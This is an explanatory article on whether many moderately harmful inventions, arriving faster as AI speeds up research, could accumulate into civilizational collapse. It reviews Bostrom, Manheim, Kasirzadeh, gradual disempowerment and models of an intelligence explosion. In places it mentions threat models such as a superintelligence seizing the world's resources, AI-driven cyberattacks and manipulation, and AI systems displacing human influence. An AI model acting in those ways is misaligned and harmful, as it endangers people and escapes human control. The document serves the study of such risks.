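# Cumulative damage from many moderately harmful technologies when AI speeds up invention

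## What does it mean for many moderately harmful inventions to add up?

Researchers on global catastrophic risk, meaning events that could kill a large share of humanity or wreck civilization worldwide, have mostly studied dangerous technologies one at a time, such as nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. A few have instead considered the combined damage from many sources. New technologies regularly cause crime, accidents, pollution or political trouble that would not bring down a civilization, and societies have usually repaired most of the damage, or learned to live with it, before much more arrived. Artificial intelligence might leave less time to recover by speeding up invention. If many harmful inventions came into use within a few years, the damage from each would still be there when the next arrived, and a weakened country might not survive a later shock that it would otherwise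 have survived.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial, and gray balls are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People have so far drawn mostly white balls and some gray ones, and Bostrom judges the total effect on human life to be overwhelmingly positive. He attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck rather than careful policy, and he points out that people cannot un-invent a technology.

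Gray balls vary widely in how much harm they do, because a harmful invention counts as gray if it leaves its civilization standing by default. Bostrom counts the actual atomic bomb as gray because it needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, and only nine states have it. Even so, the superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads, more than enough to devastate civilization. In his main thought experiment, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, instead discovers that a bomb takes only some glass, a metal object and a battery. In that case secrecy would have failed sooner or later, and Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city. Any attempt to add up gray balls has to account for how harmful each one is, since five inventions as dangerous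 as the bomb would be a very different problem from a hundred that each make fraud a little easier.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is roughly that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is broader. He proposes that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his term for the present world order, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to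 be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom defines devastation as a destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in global GDP that lasts over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The economic condition is also beyond anything on record. He cites estimates that world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

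Bostrom wrote this threshold with an event in mind, so applying it to damage that spreads over years takes some care. The count of deaths needs a time limit, because almost any persistent cause of death will eventually kill 15 per cent of a population. The GDP condition fits slow damage better because it measures how far and for how long output stays below its earlier level. Damage that a society has already repaired is therefore not counted.

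### Accumulation from a single technology

Two of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability already work by adding up smaller harms. He defines a Type-1 vulnerability as a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction make devastation extremely likely. Ease and destructiveness trade off here. A technology qualifies if it makes extreme harm moderately easy to cause, and it also qualifies if it makes moderate harm extremely easy to cause. The glass-and-battery bomb belongs to the latter case. One person could hardly ruin a civilization with it, since building hundreds of bombs and carrying them undetected to hundreds of cities would still be a formidable job. But if one person in a million were willing to use such a bomb once, that would make about 8,000 people worldwide, and they would not need to coordinate. ("Moderate" harm in this argument means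 the loss of a city.)

Bostrom contrasts this with a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. He thinks the great majority of cities might escape destruction in that world, so the invention might fall short of a civilizational vulnerability, although the threat from a well-resourced terrorist group would grow substantially. This is a good example of a serious gray ball, because the world would survive it but would need a large, permanent police effort. Bostrom asks whether one such technology is enough for devastation, but he doesn't consider what would happen to a world that had to police six of them.

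In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastation, even if nobody wants it. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, in which ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius rather than about three. He also asks how strong the incentive would have to be if civilization would fall once half the world took the damaging action. He guesses that saving each person who takes it less than 1 per cent of a year's income might be enough.

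In both types, harmful acts multiply but come from the same source, as when thousands of people use one bomb design or billions burn the same fuels. Bostrom's wording for Type-2b is a little looser ("some level of technology", where Type-1 has "some technology"), but his climate case still concerns a single process.

### Many gray balls at once

Suppose that the urn holds no black ball, or that nobody draws one, but that over a few years people draw many different gray balls. One makes it cheap to impersonate anyone on the telephone. Another lets amateurs produce new drugs at home, and another gives small gangs the means to shut down a city's water supply. A competent government could bring any one of these under control. Could their overlapping harms together weaken states and societies so much that they could not recover from a later shock that they would ordinarily survive?

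Bostrom's phrase "a set of capabilities" is broad enough to include such a combination. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* argues that the full hypothesis could therefore be true even if no single black ball exists, and proposes that an accumulation of white and gray balls might by itself make civilization fragile. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a related argument about a build-up of smaller disruptions from AI. It contrasts this argument with the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum".

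Bostrom's hypothesis still differs from the question about gray balls because it is about what people can do once they reach some level of technology, not how quickly they reach it. The same twenty inventions might be harmless if they arrived over a century and ruinous if they arrived in five years. A world could therefore be safe on Bostrom's definition, with every capability manageable once institutions have adjusted to it, and still be in danger during the adjustment. His hypothesis also requires devastation to be extremely likely, whereas a one-in-ten chance of ruin from overlapping gray balls would be worth a good deal of worry.

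Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous technique, and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable or people lose the ability to use the technique. He adds that protective technologies should ideally come before the destructive ones, and that where this is impossible the gap should be as short as possible. Gray balls have a similar window, from an invention's first serious harm until defences or rules make the harm tolerable, which we can call the time to control. If one harmful invention arrives every ten years and takes five to control, a government deals with one at a time and has five years free before the next. If two arrive every year and control still takes five years, it deals with about ten at once.

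Gray balls might also cluster without any general speed-up in invention. Bostrom revises his metaphor by imagining strings or elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags others along. DNA synthesis machines are his example of an enabling technology, and such a tool could plausibly lead to several harmful uses in quick succession. It is unclear whether clustering makes things worse on balance, because harms with a common source may also share a remedy, such as controls on one kind of machine.

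### The terms of the problem

Overlapping harms would all draw on the same state capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out its tasks through staff, money, information, authority and public compliance. Lindvall and Teorell (2017) define state capacity more abstractly as how strongly a state's policies cause the outcomes it intends. By this definition, a state can lose capacity even if all its laws stay in force. For example, a government that bans a new synthetic drug has little capacity to enforce the ban if it has no laboratory that can identify the drug.

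Resilience is a whole society's ability to absorb a shock, keep its essential functions going and recover. A hospital shows resilience when it loses its computers to an attack, treats patients with paper records and restores its systems within a week. The official definition from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, in its terminology entry *Resilience* (2017), also includes both resisting a hazard and recovering from it "in a timely and efficient manner". Graveline and Germain (2022), in *Disaster Risk Resilience*, list an ecological definition that emphasizes how much disturbance a system can absorb and an engineering definition that includes how fast it returns to equilibrium. A society that can absorb heavy blows but recovers slowly may do well when disasters are rare and badly when they come every year. When inventions arrive close together, the speed of recovery is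 probably more important than the ability to absorb shocks.

Damage accumulates when new damage arrives before people have repaired the old. For example, a police unit that needs two years to work through the cases from one new scam will have twice the backlog if a second scam of the same size arrives the day after the first. Damage compounds when earlier damage makes later damage larger or slower to repair, so the total exceeds the sum of the parts. The backlog might drive experienced investigators to resign, for instance, and the second scam would then run longer and cost its victims more than it would have alone.

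Writers on the "polycrisis", meaning crises that interact across several systems, make much the same distinction between harms that accumulate and harms that compound. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's electric-vehicle battery industry, contrasts a polycrisis with "a mere accumulation of troubles", and *Understanding polycrisis*, a review of definitions, describes the harm from entangled crises as potentially multiplicative. If moderately harmful inventions only accumulate, ten of them do at most ten times the damage of one. If they compound, nobody can work out the total damage by studying each one separately, as regulators and researchers normally do.

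The process could end in collapse if a society falls below its recovery threshold, the level of capacity below which it declines further instead of recovering. A government that can no longer pay its tax collectors may have crossed this threshold, because each year's revenue shortfall causes a larger one the next year. The triggering shock is the later event that pushes a weakened society below the threshold. A failed harvest, for instance, might force a solvent state to borrow heavily for a year but bring down a state that has already lost its credit. The trigger may be quite ordinary and unrelated to any new invention.

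Being unrecoverable is also a separate condition from meeting Bostrom's threshold for devastation. If world GDP halved for eleven years and then returned to its old path, the event would meet his threshold but still be recoverable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "irreversible collapse" only for cases in which humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable future, even if people remain alive. Conversely, a single country could fall below its recovery threshold without world GDP moving much. Failed states are therefore evidence about whether such thresholds exist, but weaker evidence about whether the whole world could cross one, because failed states have usually had outsiders in a position to help.

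The argument from many gray balls to collapse needs three claims, and the evidence for each is of a different sort:

1. Harmful inventions come into use faster than they used to. Use is what counts here, since a dangerous design that nobody builds does no damage.
2. The damage from one invention outlasts the gap before the next. This depends on the speed of repair as much as on the speed of invention.
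3. Societies weakened in this way lose the ability to recover, as opposed to recovering more slowly or learning from each blow.

Someone could agree that harmful inventions will arrive faster but reject the rest of the argument, because they expect AI to speed up defence and repair by at least as much. Someone could also agree that damage will accumulate but deny that it would come anywhere near a threshold beyond which society couldn't recover. In that case people would live for years with more crime, worse services and many avoidable deaths, but they would repair the damage once harmful inventions slowed or defences caught up. They would be poorer and more tired when the later shock came, but they would survive it.

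## Who argues that accumulated moderate harm could end in collapse?

David Manheim and Atoosa Kasirzadeh both describe a collapse without a black ball, but they differ over what builds up. Manheim writes about technology in general and argues that society comes to depend on complicated systems. This dependence can grow for decades while nothing goes wrong. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, writes about the buildup of disruption from AI, which does harm from the start. Both need to show that a weakened society could lose the ability to recover, and this is the weakest part of both arguments.

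### Manheim's fragile world

Manheim presents the accumulation of white and gray balls as a fifth vulnerability beside Bostrom's four, in which civilization collapses by default unless strong forces counteract this. He replaces the urn with a robot that explores a landscape for rewards, each of which is a new technology. A black ball would be a hidden trap that destroys the robot, but Manheim worries that the robot's own digging weakens the ground until it caves in. Under his fragile world hypothesis, if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will rise until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

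Part of this claim is easy to satisfy because of the word "indefinitely." Even a civilization with a fixed one-in-a-thousand chance of collapse each year would almost certainly collapse within ten thousand years. The important question is whether the yearly chance rises as technology develops, and the argument that it does is based on how technologies depend on one another.

Manheim uses farming as an example. A family farm once needed a blacksmith, draft animals and people to run it. It could borrow from its neighbours, who rarely had bad luck at the same time. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and the factories that make them, an internet connection and remote servers. If the servers go down, a corn farmer may be unable to irrigate, and a dairy farmer may not know how much feed is left.

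He puts this into a simple formula. Suppose a system needs all $N$ of its parts, and part $i$ fails with probability $F_i$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one part fails, and stops the system, is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-F_i).$$

If a system has 50 parts and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all of them survive is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61 per cent, so the system has about a 39 per cent chance of failing. This is less than the 50 per cent given by adding the separate chances, but nearly forty times the chance that a single part fails.

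The result depends heavily on the system needing every part. If each part had an independent spare that also failed 1 per cent of the time, both would fail only once in 10,000 tries, and the whole system would fail about 0.5 per cent of the time. The number of parts is therefore a poor guide to the risk unless we know how many have substitutes, and much of Manheim's argument is about why substitutes disappear. Spare capacity costs money. A firm that goes bankrupt can lose no more than its own value, but its failure also hurts everyone who relied on it, so firms buy less reliability than society as a whole would want. Firms also may not know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that had tried to reduce their supply chain risks discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from a single factory.

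Manheim lists three assumptions and accepts that his hypothesis fails if any is false. First, in at least one critical system, such as agriculture or communications, new technology must keep favouring efficiency over resilience. Second, economic growth must not make resources so abundant that spare capacity becomes cheap. Third, fragility must remain hard to spot. Progress in software seems most likely to undermine the third assumption, and Manheim mentions formal methods, which let programmers prove that a program behaves as specified, as a possible countermeasure.

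Fragile systems break all the time without bringing down civilization, so he adds three preconditions for collapse:

1. People cannot replace the complex systems with simpler ones, because no alternative exists or because they have lost it. Firms scrap old equipment, and old techniques vanish when the workers who knew them leave.
2. Failures are rare enough that people build systems far more complex than they can maintain or replace before one fails. Serious software flaws can last for years and through many versions, so by the time one causes trouble, the last safe version may be four or five steps back.
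3. Failures spread from system to system like dominoes, or strike many systems together because all of them rely on the same thing.

Shared failures have happened. When the customer-database company Salesforce went offline in 2019, sales work briefly stopped in many industries. The Spectre security flaws affected every processor that used a certain technique for running faster, because the weakness was in the technique. Both cases are good evidence that failures can be correlated, but the world recovered from them quickly, so they are poor evidence that a correlated failure could be too big to recover from.

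Manheim admits that his hypothesis depends on failures becoming more correlated, or larger. If they stayed independent, several happening together would be "vanishingly unlikely". For example, if five essential services each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, and their failures are independent, the probability that all five fail in the same month is one in ten billion. If all five run on one cloud provider that fails in 1 per cent of months, the probability is at least one in a hundred.

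He also argues that rarer failures can be larger. When a system fails often, people find out how fragile it is. Moderate spending on reliability makes failures less frequent but doesn't remove their causes, so people build more on top of the system between failures, and the eventual failure brings down more. A hospital whose records system crashes every month keeps paper forms and staff who know how to use them, while one whose system last crashed ten years ago may have neither. Total harm doesn't necessarily rise, since one bad week in a decade may do less harm than 120 bad afternoons. But the size of the worst failure probably matters more for recovery than the total.

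This argument fits gray balls imperfectly. A run of new scams, drugs and attacks on water supplies would cause frequent, visible failures, and Manheim reasons that frequent failures show people where they are weak. The danger he describes builds up while failures are rare. It doesn't require rapid invention, since fragility could grow through a century of white balls. The two dangers could still combine if a long period of growing dependence came before a burst of harmful inventions. In 2020 Manheim judged that the danger from this dependence was probably not yet critical, though he thought the dependence was clearly growing.

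### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh's argument is closer to the question about gray balls because it concerns accumulating harm. She contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. In the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event. Her example is Bostrom's imaginary AI that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. In the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Researchers usually classify these disruptions, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, as ethical or social risks. She limits her claim to social risks that are "critically significant".

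She divides the process into four steps taken from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. First, many different AI systems cause local disturbances. Second, these spread, but only within particular clusters, as when trading software unsettles financial markets and propaganda tools unsettle politics. A superintelligence, by contrast, could reach everything at once. Third, disruptions from different clusters make one another worse. For example, people who have lost their jobs might be easier to recruit with personalized propaganda, and the resulting politics might block help for the unemployed. Fourth, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability than to prompt a repair. Past some threshold, a small disturbance can then cause a sudden, large change.

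The argument depends mostly on society losing its ability to correct itself, since a society that could still repair itself would eventually recover. The research on tipping points that Kasirzadeh cites concerns ecosystems and the climate, and she has little direct evidence about whether governments behave the same way. Her diagram of the accumulative path shows a zigzag line, in which society partly recovers from each blow while its fragility rises overall. She says the diagram is only illustrative, with no units on the time axis, and she leaves it to others to find the critical thresholds. The overall rise in fragility is therefore an assumption, and repeated shocks might instead make a society more resilient.

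### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals steal identities through household devices, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids and communications. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of global wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

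In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already unsettled by AI manipulation, collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to work together on restoring order, and AI errors in hospitals and communication networks make the crisis worse. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely hard and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

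She says in her introduction that once systems are fragile enough, a "modest perturbation" could set off cascading failures. The story may not show this, because an attack that blacks out three continents is far from modest. Even a healthy world might not cope with it, since water pumps, hospitals, refrigerated food and payments all need electricity. Fifteen years of erosion would surely make the blackout worse, but we can't tell from the story by how much.

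MISTER only describes an eroded world that suffers an enormous shock, and even someone who rejected the idea of accumulation would expect a catastrophe there. Two other versions of the story would be more informative. One would keep the attack and leave out the erosion. The other would keep the erosion and shrink the attack to, say, a week without power in one country. If accumulated harm is what matters, the healthy world should recover from the large attack, and the eroded world should collapse after the small one.

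A more generous reading is that the attack itself results from accumulation. Kasirzadeh calls it the culmination of escalating cyber threats, and the attacks in her story become more sophisticated each time. But in that case, much of what has accumulated is the power of attackers, not unrepaired damage to society. An attack that can black out continents is a very large hazard, even if the ability to launch it developed slowly. The pathogens raise a similar problem. If people with little expertise can develop deadlier diseases, the world may already be close to one of Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerabilities, with or without the other troubles.

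The scenario also assumes that repair fails almost everywhere. New jobs never appear in large numbers, and a basic income falls short because of political constraints and corporate resistance to taxes. All of this could happen, but how well societies would repair such damage is what is in dispute. Kasirzadeh offers MISTER as an illustration and asks for computer simulations to test the hypothesis. She also claims that there is "no inherent reason" to think it less plausible than the decisive one. The accumulative path doesn't need a superintelligence, only many more of the harms that AI already causes. But it takes years, during which governments can respond, whereas a superintelligence might leave them no time.

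### Would a modern collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. But the EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Existential catastrophe* counts a collapse as existential only if it is both global and irreversible. Her reply addresses how a collapse could spread, but not whether it would be permanent. COVID-19 is an awkward example because it reached almost every country, yet world output passed its 2019 level within two years.

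Connection between countries also protects against the kind of damage that moderately harmful technologies usually do. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Connected countries can likewise make up for one another's local shortages, so they absorb small shocks better and large ones worse. A moderate harm in a few places is therefore easier to bear than it would be in a world of isolated states, but one that strikes everywhere in the same month, as new fraud software might, is harder to bear because no country has help to spare.

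Arnscheidt and colleagues take the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity as a rough marker of global catastrophe, somewhat below Bostrom's 15 per cent. They argue that researchers have paid too much attention to hazards, the events and processes that directly threaten harm, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Vulnerability determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard causes. Amplification is the growth of damage beyond the direct impact, as when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Arnscheidt and colleagues picture society as a ball resting in a valley. After a small push the ball rolls back, but after a large enough push it rolls over the hill and down the other side. If the valley becomes shallower, a smaller push is enough to send the ball over.

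The picture illustrates the idea clearly, since gray balls that wore down a society's capacity would make the valley shallower. But it is not evidence that the hill exists, and Arnscheidt and colleagues call their version "vastly oversimplified". They also admit that slow-moving hazards, and hazards that trigger one another, are hard to describe as events that each occur with some probability. Overlapping gray balls would often be hazards of this kind.

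Arnscheidt and colleagues say more than Kasirzadeh about why a collapse might be permanent. The last part of their framework is latent risk, which is dormant now but would become active if conditions changed. For example, industrialization may have depended on feedbacks that gave people rapidly growing access to energy. People have used up most of the easily accessible fossil fuels, so a society that lost advanced technology might not be able to industrialize again. However, survivors could scavenge metal from ruined cities, which would be easier than mining it. Arnscheidt and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the world could recover from a global collapse, and they describe any reasoning about the aftermath as speculative.

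Their agreement with Manheim and Kasirzadeh is also weaker support than it looks. They cite Manheim for the claim that growing complexity is often irreversible, and Kasirzadeh for the claim that AI could destabilize societies well before it matches human intelligence. Both citations are fair, but they add no new evidence for either claim.

### Why the warnings might not come

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions, which would make her hypothesis useless for assessing risk. She answers that its complexity is an advantage, because it encourages people to monitor thresholds and look for early signs of trouble. Her answer would be stronger if she specified what to measure and what result would count against the hypothesis. Without that, a country that recovered from a crisis would fit her zigzag line as well as one that didn't.

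Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives a more concrete version in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She calls the slow kind of risk "aggregative", and her main example is a financial crisis. Decades of deregulation led banks to hold less cash in reserve. For a long time this seemed harmless, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to prompt governments to tighten the rules. Once reserves fell below a certain level, an ordinary shock could spread through the whole system. She suggests stress tests, in which a central bank works out whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a hypothetical shock.

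The harms from gray balls would mostly be easy to see, since fraud and poisonings have victims who complain. People might not see how much spare capacity remains. A police force can keep answering every call by using overtime and borrowing officers from other towns, and the public notices nothing until there are no more officers to borrow. A stress test could check whether a health ministry would cope with two new drugs and a cyberattack in the same winter. The comparison with banks is good evidence that hidden erosion can lead to a sudden crisis, but it is limited because the financial system recovered from the 2008 crisis after governments rescued it.

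Vredenburgh's article replies to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who set out four ways in which humanity might survive powerful AI. In one, technical obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In another, people ban it, most likely after a serious accident. She points out that neither fully addresses aggregative risk. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, companies and governments could still build the existing systems into more and more institutions. An accident serious enough to prompt a ban might also come too late, since a weakening system can withstand shocks until it reaches its tipping point.

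Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, also argues that the precautionary principle leaves open whether to judge choices singly or together. Roughly, the principle is to avoid policies with a large enough chance of very serious harm. Suppose a regulator forbids any invention that adds more than one percentage point to the risk of collapse, and 50 inventions each add a fifth of a point. All 50 pass and together add ten points, though the regulator would have forbidden them as a single proposal. Since each new AI system also brings clear benefits, she is pessimistic that politicians will judge them together.

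### The long erosion or the last blow

Toby Ord holds that an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event, which he calls "the point where we failed" in a passage Kasirzadeh quotes. Their disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Ord's definition, reproduced in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, concerns the outcome, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, while Kasirzadeh describes how that outcome comes about. Her own hypothesis ends with a triggering event, which Ord could call the decisive moment while agreeing that long erosion had made it possible. He also recognizes slow causes, contrasting the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons with climate change, which builds up from the small effects of everyone's choices. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds no clear or uniform usage of the term.

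Nuclear weapons pose both a decisive and an accumulative risk, since a war could start in an hour but the arsenals grew over decades. Vredenburgh uses nuclear war as her example of a decisive risk, because a few people control the weapons. Kasirzadeh compares the steady build-up of nuclear weapons to the accumulative path.

If a weakened society collapses after a shock, should we blame the shock or the weakening? Suppose, using invented numbers, that a healthy society has 100 units of capacity, that it cannot recover once it falls below 40, and that losses simply add up.

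| Lost to erosion | Lost to the shock | Left after both | Left with erosion only | Left with the shock only | What was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 35 | 55 | 80 | Both |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 90 | 30 | The shock was enough |
| 65 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 80 | Erosion was enough |

All three societies fall below 40, and a historian might describe them in much the same way. Only the society in the top row properly fits the accumulative hypothesis. The attack in MISTER might well belong in the middle row. In the bottom row, the shock only determines when the society falls, because it had already passed the point of recovery.

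Splitting the blame equally is misleading even in the top row, where the society would have survived either loss alone. Erosion has reduced the size of a fatal shock from just over 60 units to just over 15. If shocks of more than 60 come once in a thousand years and shocks of more than 15 come once in ten, erosion has made collapse in any given year a hundred times more likely. A fatal shock was then bound to come soon, so erosion seems to deserve most of the blame. If shocks of more than 15 were nearly as rare as shocks of more than 60, erosion would have made little difference to the risk, and the final shock would deserve more of the blame.

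Arnscheidt and colleagues report a consensus among collapse researchers that a particular hazard may start a collapse, but that feedbacks inside the society carry it through. This doesn't necessarily favour blaming erosion, because a society can have strong internal feedbacks without having eroded. For example, a healthy country whose hospitals, water and payments all depend on one power grid could fall apart after a large enough blackout.

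### Losing influence without suffering damage

Writers now use the word "accumulative" for several different dangers. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies it to risk that develops as people use AI repeatedly, and such risk could come from a single product. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists mass unemployment, the erosion of shared knowledge, the concentration of power, the locking-in of values and "enfeeblement" as accumulative risks. Some of these are closer to a loss of control than to a build-up of damage.

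Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the idea of losing control most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work and participation. If AI replaces that work, the need disappears. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. In the milder form, which they call relative disempowerment, people may stay rich while the economy booms and their influence over it shrinks. In the more extreme form, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Neither form needs a triggering shock, so the argument is harder to reconcile with Ord's single decisive event than anything in MISTER.

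The milder form also causes none of the damage that gray balls do. Tax offices, power grids and police laboratories might all work better, and world GDP could grow every year, so Bostrom's test for devastation would never be met. In a society worn down by gray balls, people still make the decisions, but the agencies that should carry them out are failing. The two dangers could be connected, because an overloaded government might hand more and more of its work to AI to keep up with the damage.

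## Would AI bring harmful inventions into use faster?

The argument from many gray balls to collapse starts with the claim that harmful inventions come into use faster than they used to. An invention causes harm in four steps. Someone has the idea, someone turns it into a working device or method, the invention spreads to users, and its use hurts somebody. With a new synthetic drug, for example, a chemist thinks of a molecule, someone finds a cheap way to make it, dealers start selling it, and some buyers die. AI could speed up some of these steps a great deal and others hardly at all.

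### Delays and shortages

A slow step between invention and use delays new technologies, but it reduces how many arrive each year only if it can handle a limited number at once. Suppose every new medicine needs eight years of trials, but any number of trials can run at once. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for medicines, ten times as many medicines would reach patients each year, starting eight years later. But if there were only enough doctors and volunteers to test 50 medicines a year, no more than 50 a year could reach patients.

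Shortening the delay between idea and use can also cause a temporary rush of inventions, even if people don't have more ideas. Suppose people think of one harmful invention a year and each takes ten years to come into use. If AI cuts the delay to five years for every idea from 2030 onward, the ideas of 2025 to 2029 and those of 2030 to 2034 all come into use between 2035 and 2039. The arrival rate doubles for those five years and then returns to one a year.

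### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could compress a hundred years of technological progress into ten. They start from a standard economic model of research:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=\alpha S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology, $A$ is its present level, $S$ is total research effort, and $\alpha$ is a constant. They set $\lambda$ at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and $\beta$ at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, roughly its historical rate, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year.

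Making technology grow ten times as fast takes far more than ten times the research effort. Effort would have to jump about 21-fold at once and then grow by 40 per cent a year, reaching about 620 times today's level after a decade. Without the initial jump, it would have to roughly double every year.

AI systems might multiply this fast, though human researchers could not. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the computing power available for running AI was growing by about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 every year. In their conservative scenario, the number grows only fivefold a year, but that still makes it nearly ten million times larger after ten years. Their formula then gives more than three hundred years of progress in that decade.

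That decade starts only when AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected this within two decades and thought it fairly likely within years. They also allowed for a lag of a few years before extra research turns into new technology, which they said would delay the speed-up but not cancel it. They are right about lags, but shortages of laboratories or equipment could permanently limit the speed-up.

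MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the worry about shortages by arguing that progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could be fast enough to raise the average across fields even if medicine stood still. With so much AI thinking available, researchers could also plan each experiment in great detail and get more out of old data. Investors would have strong reasons to build more laboratories. To be safe, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million.

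Their reply works only if extra thinking keeps making up for missing experiments at much the same rate. In a footnote, they try a model in which it doesn't, because researchers first do the tasks they can share out and eventually have to wait for experiments that must happen one after another. Growth in technology then rises with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort raises the growth rate only about 13-fold, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". Growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, the average over the decade is about seven times the normal rate, which would bring roughly 70 years of progress. The growing difficulty of finding ideas, which this estimate leaves out, would lower it further. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how research works at a scale nobody has observed.

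Even if the forecast of a century of progress in a decade is correct, we could not infer from it how many gray balls to expect. The model's growth rate is for productivity, roughly how much an economy can produce from the same labour and equipment, and a new way to defraud pensioners adds nothing to that. Most gray balls would also be too small to count among what MacAskill and Moorhouse call grand challenges, their main interest, which are developments important enough that handling them well or badly would noticeably change the value of the whole future.

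Their argument is more directly about how much time there would be to respond. If technology sped up tenfold and people did not, they write, it would be as if the century since 1925 had brought the same inventions but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Regulators would have to deal with the same number of harmful inventions in a tenth of the working hours.

### Faster AI is not the same as faster invention

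AI can also speed up research on AI itself. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether this could pack years of AI progress into months. The paper's 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic and the prominent academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to Anthropic figures cited in the paper, AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025.

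Their estimate depends on whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Using averages from earlier studies, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which AI would be improving more than ten times as fast as today. The calculation assumes that AI does all of the research and that nothing else slows it down. The underlying estimates are also uncertain, because they come from only three subfields of AI research, and in two of these the plausible range includes values at which progress would fade out.

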